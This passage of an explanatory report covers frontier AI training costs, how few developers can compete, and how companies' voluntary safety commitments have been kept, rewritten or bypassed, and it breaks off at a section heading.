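# Why few organisations can train frontier AI, and whether their safety commitments last

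## Background: frontier training runs and voluntary safety commitments

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. There are very few of them. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest models available to the public, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are close behind, and a larger group of companies, many of them Chinese, follows some months later. Voluntary promises account for much of the restraint on these companies. Why the group is so small is connected to whether its promises hold once a rival pulls ahead or profits grow, because the number of competitors affects both how much pressure each one feels and how easily they can agree.

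### Training runs and training compute

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. In the basic procedure for text, the model predicts the next word of a passage. The training program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The program repeats this over trillions of words.

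The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training gives the model its broad base of information and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct mathematics or working code. Developers run many experiments to settle the design before they begin the final training run, which produces the released model. This kind of research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on computing.

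Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Some developers publish the figure. For others, the research group Epoch AI estimates it from what is known about the model, the hardware or the budget, as Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains.

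One common estimate starts from the model itself. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^26 FLOP. Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. An Nvidia H100, the chip that defines the unit "H100-equivalent", performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a single chip would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, while 100,000 chips would need 29 days.

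According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models had been growing about fivefold a year.

Developers pay for this because it has worked. With more compute, they can train a larger model, which can represent more patterns, on more data. The model's prediction error then falls fairly smoothly, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a roughly constant fraction of the error that training can still remove. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how these gains became so consistent that people called them scaling laws. The laws are observed regularities, and they predict average error much better than they predict when a model will acquire a particular skill.

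In late 2024 journalists declared scaling dead, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people. Its successor, GPT-5, probably took less training compute but still beat it on a range of tests. By then much of the improvement was coming from better post-training and from letting models work through a problem at length before answering. The size of the final training run is therefore an imperfect guide to which model is best. Computing power still matters, though, because models that reason at length need more of it both in training and in use. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, with entries up to November 2026, still concludes that more compute, power and data have consistently brought better performance.

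Frontier AI developers fund their training runs in different ways. Google uses revenue from search advertising and its cloud business, and Meta uses revenue from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic had no older business to fund them, so they raise capital from outside investors and earn revenue from subscriptions and usage fees. xAI has relied on investors and on Musk's other companies. Microsoft and Amazon train their own models and have also invested large sums in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. These differences probably affect what a pause in training would cost each company. Google could stop training for a quarter and still pay its staff from advertising revenue, whereas a company whose investors expect it to lead might struggle to raise its next funding round if it paused.

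### Voluntary safety commitments

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about safety that no law required when the developer made it. Four dates give the outline:

- July 2023: seven companies accept the terms in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks.
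- May 2024: sixteen organisations sign the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- September 2026: President Trump and six technology executives sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

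When companies make promises to a government, the government convenes them and they all accept the same text. The White House commitments of 2023 covered, among other things, security testing before release and the protection of unreleased model weights. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found much of the wording vague. The scope also changed between versions. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than any the industry had released. The September 2023 text applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best so, unlike the July text, it could cover a new model from a company well behind the leaders.

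A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it will apply. The typical framework names a capability, such as helping a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. It describes how the company will test for that capability and what safeguards must be in place once a model has it. Many frameworks add a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment if those safeguards are not ready. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of them set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

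Safety commitments can be unilateral, holding whatever competitors do, or competitor-contingent, applying only if competitors behave in a stated way or are far enough behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described its policy as one it was "unilaterally adopting", a description that later needed some qualification.

Agreements in which developers make promises to one another are much rarer. The Accord contains a limited one. Its signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* makes every company responsible for its own technology. No signatory promises to slow down if the others do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives companies a place to exchange safety information. Its six members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

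The categories overlap. The Seoul signatories promised two governments that they would each publish a safety framework, so a promise in the first category was meant to produce a document in the second. A voluntary commitment can also become a legal requirement. California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Voluntary measures appeal to governments because companies can try different methods and one set of commitments can work across several legal systems. The drawbacks, according to Wang and colleagues, are that there are no penalties for breaking the commitments and often nobody checks whether companies keep them. The White House set up no mechanism in 2023 to monitor the companies that signed its voluntary commitments.

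### How a commitment can fail

A commitment is durable if it is still in force, unweakened and obeyed once keeping it goes against the company's interests. If a company promises only what it would have done anyway, keeping that promise is little evidence of durability.

The simplest way a voluntary commitment can fail is that the company does not carry it out. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Companies that signed the Seoul commitments were due to publish safety frameworks by the February 2025 summit in France, and some missed that deadline by a wide margin. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*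 lists six with no published framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Partial compliance is harder to spot, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its promise if it discloses nothing.

A company can also rewrite the promise. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. A revision does not necessarily weaken a policy. Anthropic (2023) warned that rapid changes would almost certainly be necessary, and the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. But version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, found that the company kept its existing protections but loosened its promises about future ones. The loosened promises matter more for durability,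 because the future protections were the expensive ones.

A company can also leave the text unchanged and invoke an exception. A footnote in Anthropic's earlier policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this made every commitment in the document conditional in principle, though many readers had taken the pause commitment as binding. They also warn that relying on such a clause would give the company an incentive to argue that its own model added little to the danger, even when it added a lot.

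In the remaining case, nobody breaks a promise, but a developer that never made one reaches the frontier. xAI was not among the sixteen companies that had joined the White House commitments by July 2024, although it did sign at Seoul. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), were not among the original Seoul signatories. Established companies can also be missing from an agreement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting on the Accord but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

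This last failure tends to cause the others. Exceptions are written for cases where a strong competitor lacks safeguards, and such a case is also the best argument for rewriting a commitment. Anthropic made that argument in 2026, saying that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not, less careful developers might take the lead.

### Two views of a small group

Some argue that safety commitments are easier to agree on and monitor when few companies are involved. Six companies can settle on a one-page text, but sixty would probably struggle to agree on the definitions. A breach also has a fair chance of being discovered, because a run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks is hard to hide, employees move between the companies, and rivals examine each other's models as soon as they appear. Each company's conduct matters more than it would in a crowded industry.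 If there are only five companies, one firm's restraint covers a large part of the total risk, and one defection may end an arrangement that benefits them all. The same companies also meet again with every new generation of models, which gives each a reason to protect its reputation and the others a chance to retaliate. On this view, the main concern is new entrants, because each is one more company to persuade and monitor.

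Others hold that a small group races harder and is accountable to no one. A company with two or three close rivals knows exactly who would gain if it paused, and the reward for finishing first may be very large. At the signing of the Accord, Trump said that "you're probably not going to have a second place". Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to do it alone. The separate complaint about accountability is that a handful of companies own the machines and employ most of the people who understand the models, so they can write the standards and then certify that they have met them. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said that the Accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", and MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) notes that it sets no consequences for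 breaches. A group small enough to agree on strict rules could also agree on weak ones, and customers or governments who dislike the result have few other suppliers.

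## What a frontier model costs, and why the cost limits the number of developers

### The price of a final training run

Frontier developers rarely publish what their training runs cost, so outsiders estimate the cost from the hardware. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, June 2024) provides the standard estimates, covering 45 models that each ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release. A later version of the full paper, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, uses 41 models and finds that costs grew at the same rate.

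A developer that buys chips still owns them when the run ends, so the method charges the run only for the value that the chips lose in the meantime. Chips lose value because newer ones do more work per dollar. Cottier and colleagues put the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip worth about 72% of its price after twelve months. For a run much shorter than a year, the sum is close to

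hardware cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × chip-years × 0.32

where a chip-year is one chip working for one year, and 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. Electricity comes on top: chip-hours × power per chip × an allowance for cooling × the price of a kilowatt-hour.

The earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP training run on 100,000 H100s needs almost 8,000 chip-years. If each chip cost $40,000 including its share of the servers and network (a round figure for illustration), the hardware would lose about $100 million in value during the run, but the whole cluster would cost $4 billion to buy.

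As a cross-check, Cottier and colleagues multiplied each model's chip-hours by what cloud companies charged to rent the same chips. These estimates were about twice as high on average, as expected, because most frontier developers own their hardware or negotiate rates below the list price. Costs have grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 by the first method (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5 times by the second, so the trend is more trustworthy than the price of any single model. The trend is still sensitive to guesses about the value of Google's in-house chips, which had no market price because Google had never sold them. Without the models that depend on those guesses, growth was about three times a year.

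By the first method, OpenAI's GPT-4, published in March 2023, cost about $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra about $30 million. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected a run to cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. That date is now close, but company accounts, though much more informative about total spending than before, do not give the cost of individual runs. The best partial check is Denain and Wu's (2026) estimate, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, that OpenAI's 2024 compute budget included about $500 million for the final runs of all its released models, including GPT-4.5. On the trend line, the most expensive single run of early 2025 would have cost a little over $200 million, which is roughly consistent with that estimate.

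### Final run, research budget, purchase price

Published prices for "a frontier model" range from tens of millions of dollars to tens of billions, mainly because people are pricing different things.

| Sum | What it covers | GPT-4 | A later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Hardware value used up, plus electricity, in the run that produced the released model | $40 million | About $500 million for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 |
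| Research and development compute | The final run plus experiments, failed attempts and models nobody released | $90 million (hardware only) | About $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024 |
| Purchase price | The whole cluster, paid up front | $800 million | $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre |

The GPT-4 figures come from Cottier and colleagues, the OpenAI totals from Denain and Wu, and the price of a data centre from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

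OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its research and development compute. The rest went to small and medium-scale experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and other work. Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. For each released model, they converted the training compute into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Final runs came to 12% of research compute at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The MiniMax share depends heavily on a rough guess about one video model, and falls to about 12% without that model family.

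Cottier and colleagues assumed that the total compute behind a model was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, whereas OpenAI's spending implies a factor of ten. Part of the gap exists because a company's yearly research budget includes work that never feeds into a particular model. Another part comes from measuring dollars instead of operations, since experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does and so cost more per FLOP. Even allowing for both, a newcomer that budgeted only for the final run would badly underestimate its own costs, unless it could borrow the leaders' discoveries and skip most of the experiments.

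Anthropic's accounts are the most recent evidence. The company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion. Only $2.38 billion of that went on serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and its staff's use of Claude. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, and OpenAI's about threefold. Both rates are faster than the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues found for final training runs, though total spending also includes the cost of serving a rapidly growing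 number of customers.

### High fixed cost, low cost per use

A developer pays for research and training once, however many people use the model. Vipra and Korinek (2023) base their analysis in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* on this cost structure. A high fixed cost and a low cost per use create large economies of scale, meaning that the average cost falls as output grows. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $1 per million tokens to run. A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens has an average cost of $11 per million, and one that sells 1,000 trillion has an average cost of $2 per million. The smaller developer cannot match the larger one's price without losing money, even if its model is just as good.

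Vipra and Korinek also pointed to economies of scope. The same model can plan a holiday and check computer code, so one developer can serve many industries more cheaply than separate specialists could. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the market at lower total cost than several. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where training costs less and more engineers know how to do it. Their argument was partly a reply to a leaked May 2023 memo in which a Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had significant protection from competitors.

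In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.02 billion serving customers who paid it $1.16 billion, so its cost per use was not low. That left 12 cents of each dollar for everything else. A year later, according to Tom's Hardware's figures, it kept 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, or 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and the fees it pays to cloud companies that resell Claude. This is much closer to the low cost per use that Vipra and Korinek described.

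Growth does not always make a model cheaper to serve, though. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, Anthropic secured $5 billion of short-term computing capacity that quarter, at significantly higher prices than under its long contracts, and returned to an operating loss. When chips are scarce, serving a new customer can cost more than serving existing ones. Such shortages weaken the tendency towards monopoly while they last, because even the largest firm cannot serve everyone who wants its product.

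### How many firms fit

A small model of entry makes the link between cost and numbers exact. Suppose that n identical firms sell the same product, that each chooses how much to supply, and that the price falls in a straight line as total supply rises. This is Cournot competition, a standard model in economics. If the price is a − bQ for a total supply of Q, and each unit costs c to produce, then every firm ends up with an operating profit of

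S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b.

Before fixed costs, each firm earns a profit of S/(n + 1)², where S measures the size of the market and n is the number of firms. The denominator is squared because an extra rival both takes customers from the others and pushes down the price. Each firm must also cover a fixed cost F, so firms keep entering only while S/(n + 1)² is at least F.

If the market size S is 100 and each firm's fixed cost F is 4, the market can support four firms. Each earns 100/25 = 4, which exactly covers its cost, and a fifth firm would reduce everyone's earnings to 100/36, or about 2.8. If F rose 2.4 times, to 9.6, and S stayed the same, three firms would earn 6.25 each and lose money, but two would earn 11.1 each and survive. One year of cost growth at the rate Cottier and colleagues measured would therefore cut the number of firms from four to two. If S also rose 2.4 times,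 all four would stay.

The number of firms the market can support depends on the square root of S/F, so going from four firms to eight requires the market to grow more than threefold relative to the fixed cost. Price competition also limits the number. If the firms with F = 4 had agreed to charge the monopoly price, they would have shared a profit of 25, enough for six of them to cover their costs.

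Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold, while its spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. If the whole market had grown in those proportions, the model would imply room for seven firms instead of four. But Anthropic's growth overstates the market's, because the company was also winning business from its rivals. A more basic weakness of the model is that it treats F as set by technology, when frontier developers choose how much to spend.

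### Sutton's argument

The economist John Sutton built a theory of industry structure on this point in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A cost is sunk if a firm cannot get the money back by leaving the market. Some sunk costs are exogenous, meaning that technology sets them. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size, so when the market for salt doubles, there is room for more plants. Other sunk costs, mainly advertising and research, are endogenous, meaning that firms choose them to make customers prefer their product. A given improvement earns more in a larger market, so as the market grows, existing firms spend more on competing with each other, which uses up revenue that could have supported new firms. Sutton compared food and drink industries across six countries. For products with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, larger markets tended to be less concentrated.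 For heavily advertised products, a few firms kept a large share in markets of any size.

If S in the entry model grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while F stays at 4, there is room for 14 firms. If rivalry also drives F up tenfold, to 40, there is still room for only four.

A simple contest model, which is not Sutton's own, explains why spending might keep pace with the market. Let n firms compete for total revenue V, and let a firm's share be its spending raised to the power r, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all firms. When r is 1, shares are proportional to spending. When r is above 1, a firm that outspends its rivals gains more than in proportion. Each firm's best choice is then to spend

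rV(n − 1)/n²,

which doubles whenever V doubles. Firms can break even only if n is no greater than r/(r − 1). With r = 1.25 the limit is five firms, and with r = 1.5 it is three, whether the market is worth $10 billion or $1 trillion.

Frontier AI fits this account fairly well. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, as its revenue grew rapidly. The company evidently thinks it has to keep spending to hold its position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

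Sutton's limit applies only if two conditions hold. First, customers must be willing to pay for a better model, and many are content with a cheaper one that does the job. Second, the market must not divide into separate niches, where being the best at one task wins few customers elsewhere. MiniMax, for example, earned about a third of its 2025 revenue from video products, which a better coding model does little to threaten. However, economies of scope work against niches. If one expensive general model beats specialised models in most niches, the same research spending wins customers in many markets, and competing becomes more expensive.

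### Chips, power and talent

Even an entrant with enough money may be unable to buy the computing power it needs. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that the industry was still not buying enough computing power to meet demand. Frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, but they have reserved a great deal of future capacity. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has agreed to take some Google-designed chips as late as 2031. A newcomer has to wait behind those orders or pay higher prices on the short-term market.

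A developer may also have to buy computing power from a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with computing power, resell its models and offer their own. Anthropic warned investors that these companies can see its pricing and could favour their own products, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. A smaller company would have even less protection against this.

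Electricity made up only 2 to 6% of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely. Getting enough of it in one place is much harder than paying for it. Gemini Ultra needed about 35 megawatts. Five data centres now under development for Anthropic will supply 1,428 megawatts to computing equipment, about 40 times as much. A site needs a large grid connection, permits and an experienced builder. These take time to assemble, so Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack went to several developers that already had them.

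Skilled staff are scarce because, as Vipra and Korinek pointed out, it takes years to learn to build frontier models, so higher pay does not quickly produce more people who can do it. A new company must recruit from the leaders, and few people will move to a weaker laboratory without a large pay rise. Pay, including shares, made up 29 to 49% of development cost for the four models. The number of credited contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4. This evidence is from 2023 and earlier, and compute bills have grown enormously since. Still, experienced researchers can leave whenever they like, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, whereas the chips and power sites are under contract for years.

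### Investors who pay before any profit

The entry model requires each firm to earn back its fixed cost from customers. However, investors can pay that cost first. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Lenders have also been willing to finance frontier computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose arranged to borrow $34.5 billion, buy Google-designed computing systems and lease them for five years to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The main part of that protected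 debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion is unprotected and repaid last, so its lenders asked for 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

That seems right for the companies already at the frontier, but it is weaker evidence about newcomers. Anthropic had a leading product and billions in revenue when it borrowed, and its guarantors, Broadcom and Google, profit when more of these chips are used. A start-up would need a similar sponsor, and the few firms able to act as one could choose which start-ups to back.

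Investors can fund the fixed cost before revenue covers it, but they rely on forecasts of the future market. If those forecasts are too optimistic, more firms enter than the market can support, and some later fail. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that if revenue grew fivefold in a year when the company had planned for tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". There may therefore be more frontier developers during a boom than can last.

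These long contracts also affect what a pause in training would cost. Anthropic's commitments had reached about $895 billion by early November, of which $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months of the end of September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. That $69.8 billion is about a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and Anthropic would owe much of it even if it stopped training and left the chips idle. But Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and has more demand than it can serve, so it could use many of the idle ones to serve paying customers. For a company in that position, the main harm from a pause would come later, when a rival that had kept training released a better model and drew customers away.

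## How many developers are at the frontier and how computing power is divided

The number of rivals a frontier developer has depends on how close to the leader another company must be to count. The number of models above a fixed amount of training compute is growing fast, but the number close to the largest training run of their time has stayed small since 2010. Ranking companies by chips, revenue or users gives a different list in each case.

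### Models above a fixed threshold

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models developers would train with more than 10^26 FLOP. A notable model is one that set a record on a test, drew many citations or users, cost a lot to train or had clear historical importance. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to exceed that threshold, in February 2025. The median projection was about 10 such models by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

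The projection begins with the largest training run in each future year:

compute of the largest run = price of the cluster × operations per second per dollar × length of the run

The leading clusters of early 2025 cost about $3 billion, enough to buy about 83,000 H100 chips at $36,000 each, including each chip's share of the servers and network. If the chips ran at 40% of 10^15 operations a second for 100 days, they would perform almost 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI then compared other models since 2010 with the largest training run of their time. A few came close, but most were far smaller. It assumed that this pattern would roughly hold, drew each future year's models from it at random, and counted how many exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

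| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Those with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their investment, and only one or two developers sustain even that level of investment. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect trillions of dollars in revenue. Training all the models in that scenario would take about 700 gigawatts of power, which Epoch AI considered plausible but unlikely. Even in the conservative scenario, the number of models above the threshold grows sixfold between 2027 and 2030, because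 training runs grow while the threshold stays fixed. A law that applies above a fixed amount of compute therefore covers more models every year.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute available for AI, assigned 30 to 40% of it to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes. Its median forecast was 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. Epoch AI used a different method and got a similar result, with a median that reaches 80 about a year earlier. The two forecasts are less independent than they look, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models and would miss the same models.

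### Models close to the largest run

Epoch AI counted the models each year that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run up to that point. The median since 2010 is three models a year. The count has risen by about 11% a year, but the trend is so weak that Epoch AI still thought three was a reasonable guess for any given year.

A company can easily drop out of this count. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI assumed, a model that matches today's record will have used less than a tenth of the record compute in about 18 months. A company has to keep training bigger models to stay near the frontier, whereas training one model with 10^26 FLOP keeps it in the fixed-threshold total permanently.

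Kumar and Manning expected many more models within a factor of ten of the largest run, at 14 to 16 a year (90% interval 6 to 35). The number of developers who can train at the largest scale depends heavily on the share of the year's training compute that goes into the biggest model. At most two can if it takes half, and up to twenty if it takes 5%. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to join, such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral. Only xAI has since kept pace in computing power, and Microsoft had already hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. Both forecasts count models rather than developers, so the forecast of 14 to 16 could still come true without more companies, for example if five developers each released three large models a year.

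Counting companies by what they can spend gives a similarly short list. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted only five companies in spring 2026 that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model requires. The group is even smaller by revenue. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to account for most of the frontier market, and every other company that mainly develops models was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025. The ranking is different by number of users. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, about a billion each for Google's Gemini and Meta AI, and far fewer for Anthropic's Claude.

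### Checking the forecasts

Epoch AI tested its method by using only data up to 2022 to predict how many new models in 2024 would exceed each of four high thresholds. It was off by five models on average. When it forecast from 2019 instead, the average error was 8.5. Errors of this size matter much more for a forecast of 10 models than for one of 200.

The figure of 30 is harder to check because developers now disclose little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable systems were also the least transparent. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year since then, it would now be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either growth has slowed or companies have not published the figures for larger runs, and probably both are partly true.

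The total number of models has also fallen short of Epoch AI's projections. The AI Index found fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, whereas even Epoch AI's conservative scenario added three or four a year. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, uses a much looser definition of a frontier model and counts 168 in 2024, 164 in 2025 and 23 in the first part of 2026. Some of the shortfall will disappear as Epoch AI adds older models to its database, since a small model may need years to collect enough citations to qualify.

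When a developer keeps a model's training compute secret, Epoch AI can compare the model's test scores with those of models known to have passed a compute threshold. This worked reasonably well when better scores usually meant more compute, but it is less reliable now that better post-training can lift a smaller model's scores above a larger one's. The leading companies certainly own or rent enough chips to have trained 30 models above 10^26 FLOP, because a developer with a million H100-equivalents could train one such model in a month using a tenth of them. Outsiders don't know whether the companies chose to do so.

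### Computing power by developer

A fleet of chips is harder to hide than the size of a training run because it leaves traces in power contracts, company accounts and satellite images. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the world's operating total. Its fuller September estimates, published in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cover all the computing power a developer uses for research, training and serving customers. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

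| Developer | End of 2024 (million H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

The five developers' 2025 medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers had 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running, and 6.1 million would be slightly more than half. However, a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for Google and Meta, which start from the chips those companies had bought, so the total would fall to about 5.7 million, or 47%. It is therefore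 likely, but not certain, that the five developers had under half of the running chips.

Computing power is divided fairly evenly among the five developers. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' shares, and one divided by that sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. For these five developers, that number is about 4.5, almost the same as a year earlier. No developer had more computing power than the others could realistically match.

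The estimates rest on evidence of uneven quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converted into chips using Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave a similar figure, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, which has a reason to understate its competitor's size, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported spending was 42% of OpenAI's, which would suggest an even smaller fleet, but Anthropic uses cheaper chips and may have added most of them late in the year. One or two Amazon sites gave it 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above one million is plausible.

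All five developers are American. Epoch AI believes that they had more computing power than any Chinese company, but has not yet made comparable estimates for Chinese companies. As one indication of the gap, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Owning chips and using them

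OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Microsoft and Amazon have enormous numbers of chips, but their own laboratories appear to be well behind those at Google and Meta, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Google shows how far ownership and use can differ. It owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running. Half of its AI computing power served Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies and also sells businesses access to Gemini. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, so

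DeepMind's use ≈ 3.4 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million.

The two percentages are rough guesses, so the interval for DeepMind is wide. The estimate for Meta is similarly uncertain, because Meta uses perhaps half of its computing power to choose posts and advertisements for its users.

A company that owns its chips can move them between its businesses, so Google could give DeepMind more chips by renting out fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow only as fast as other companies will supply them with computing power.

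### How fast the leaders' share could grow

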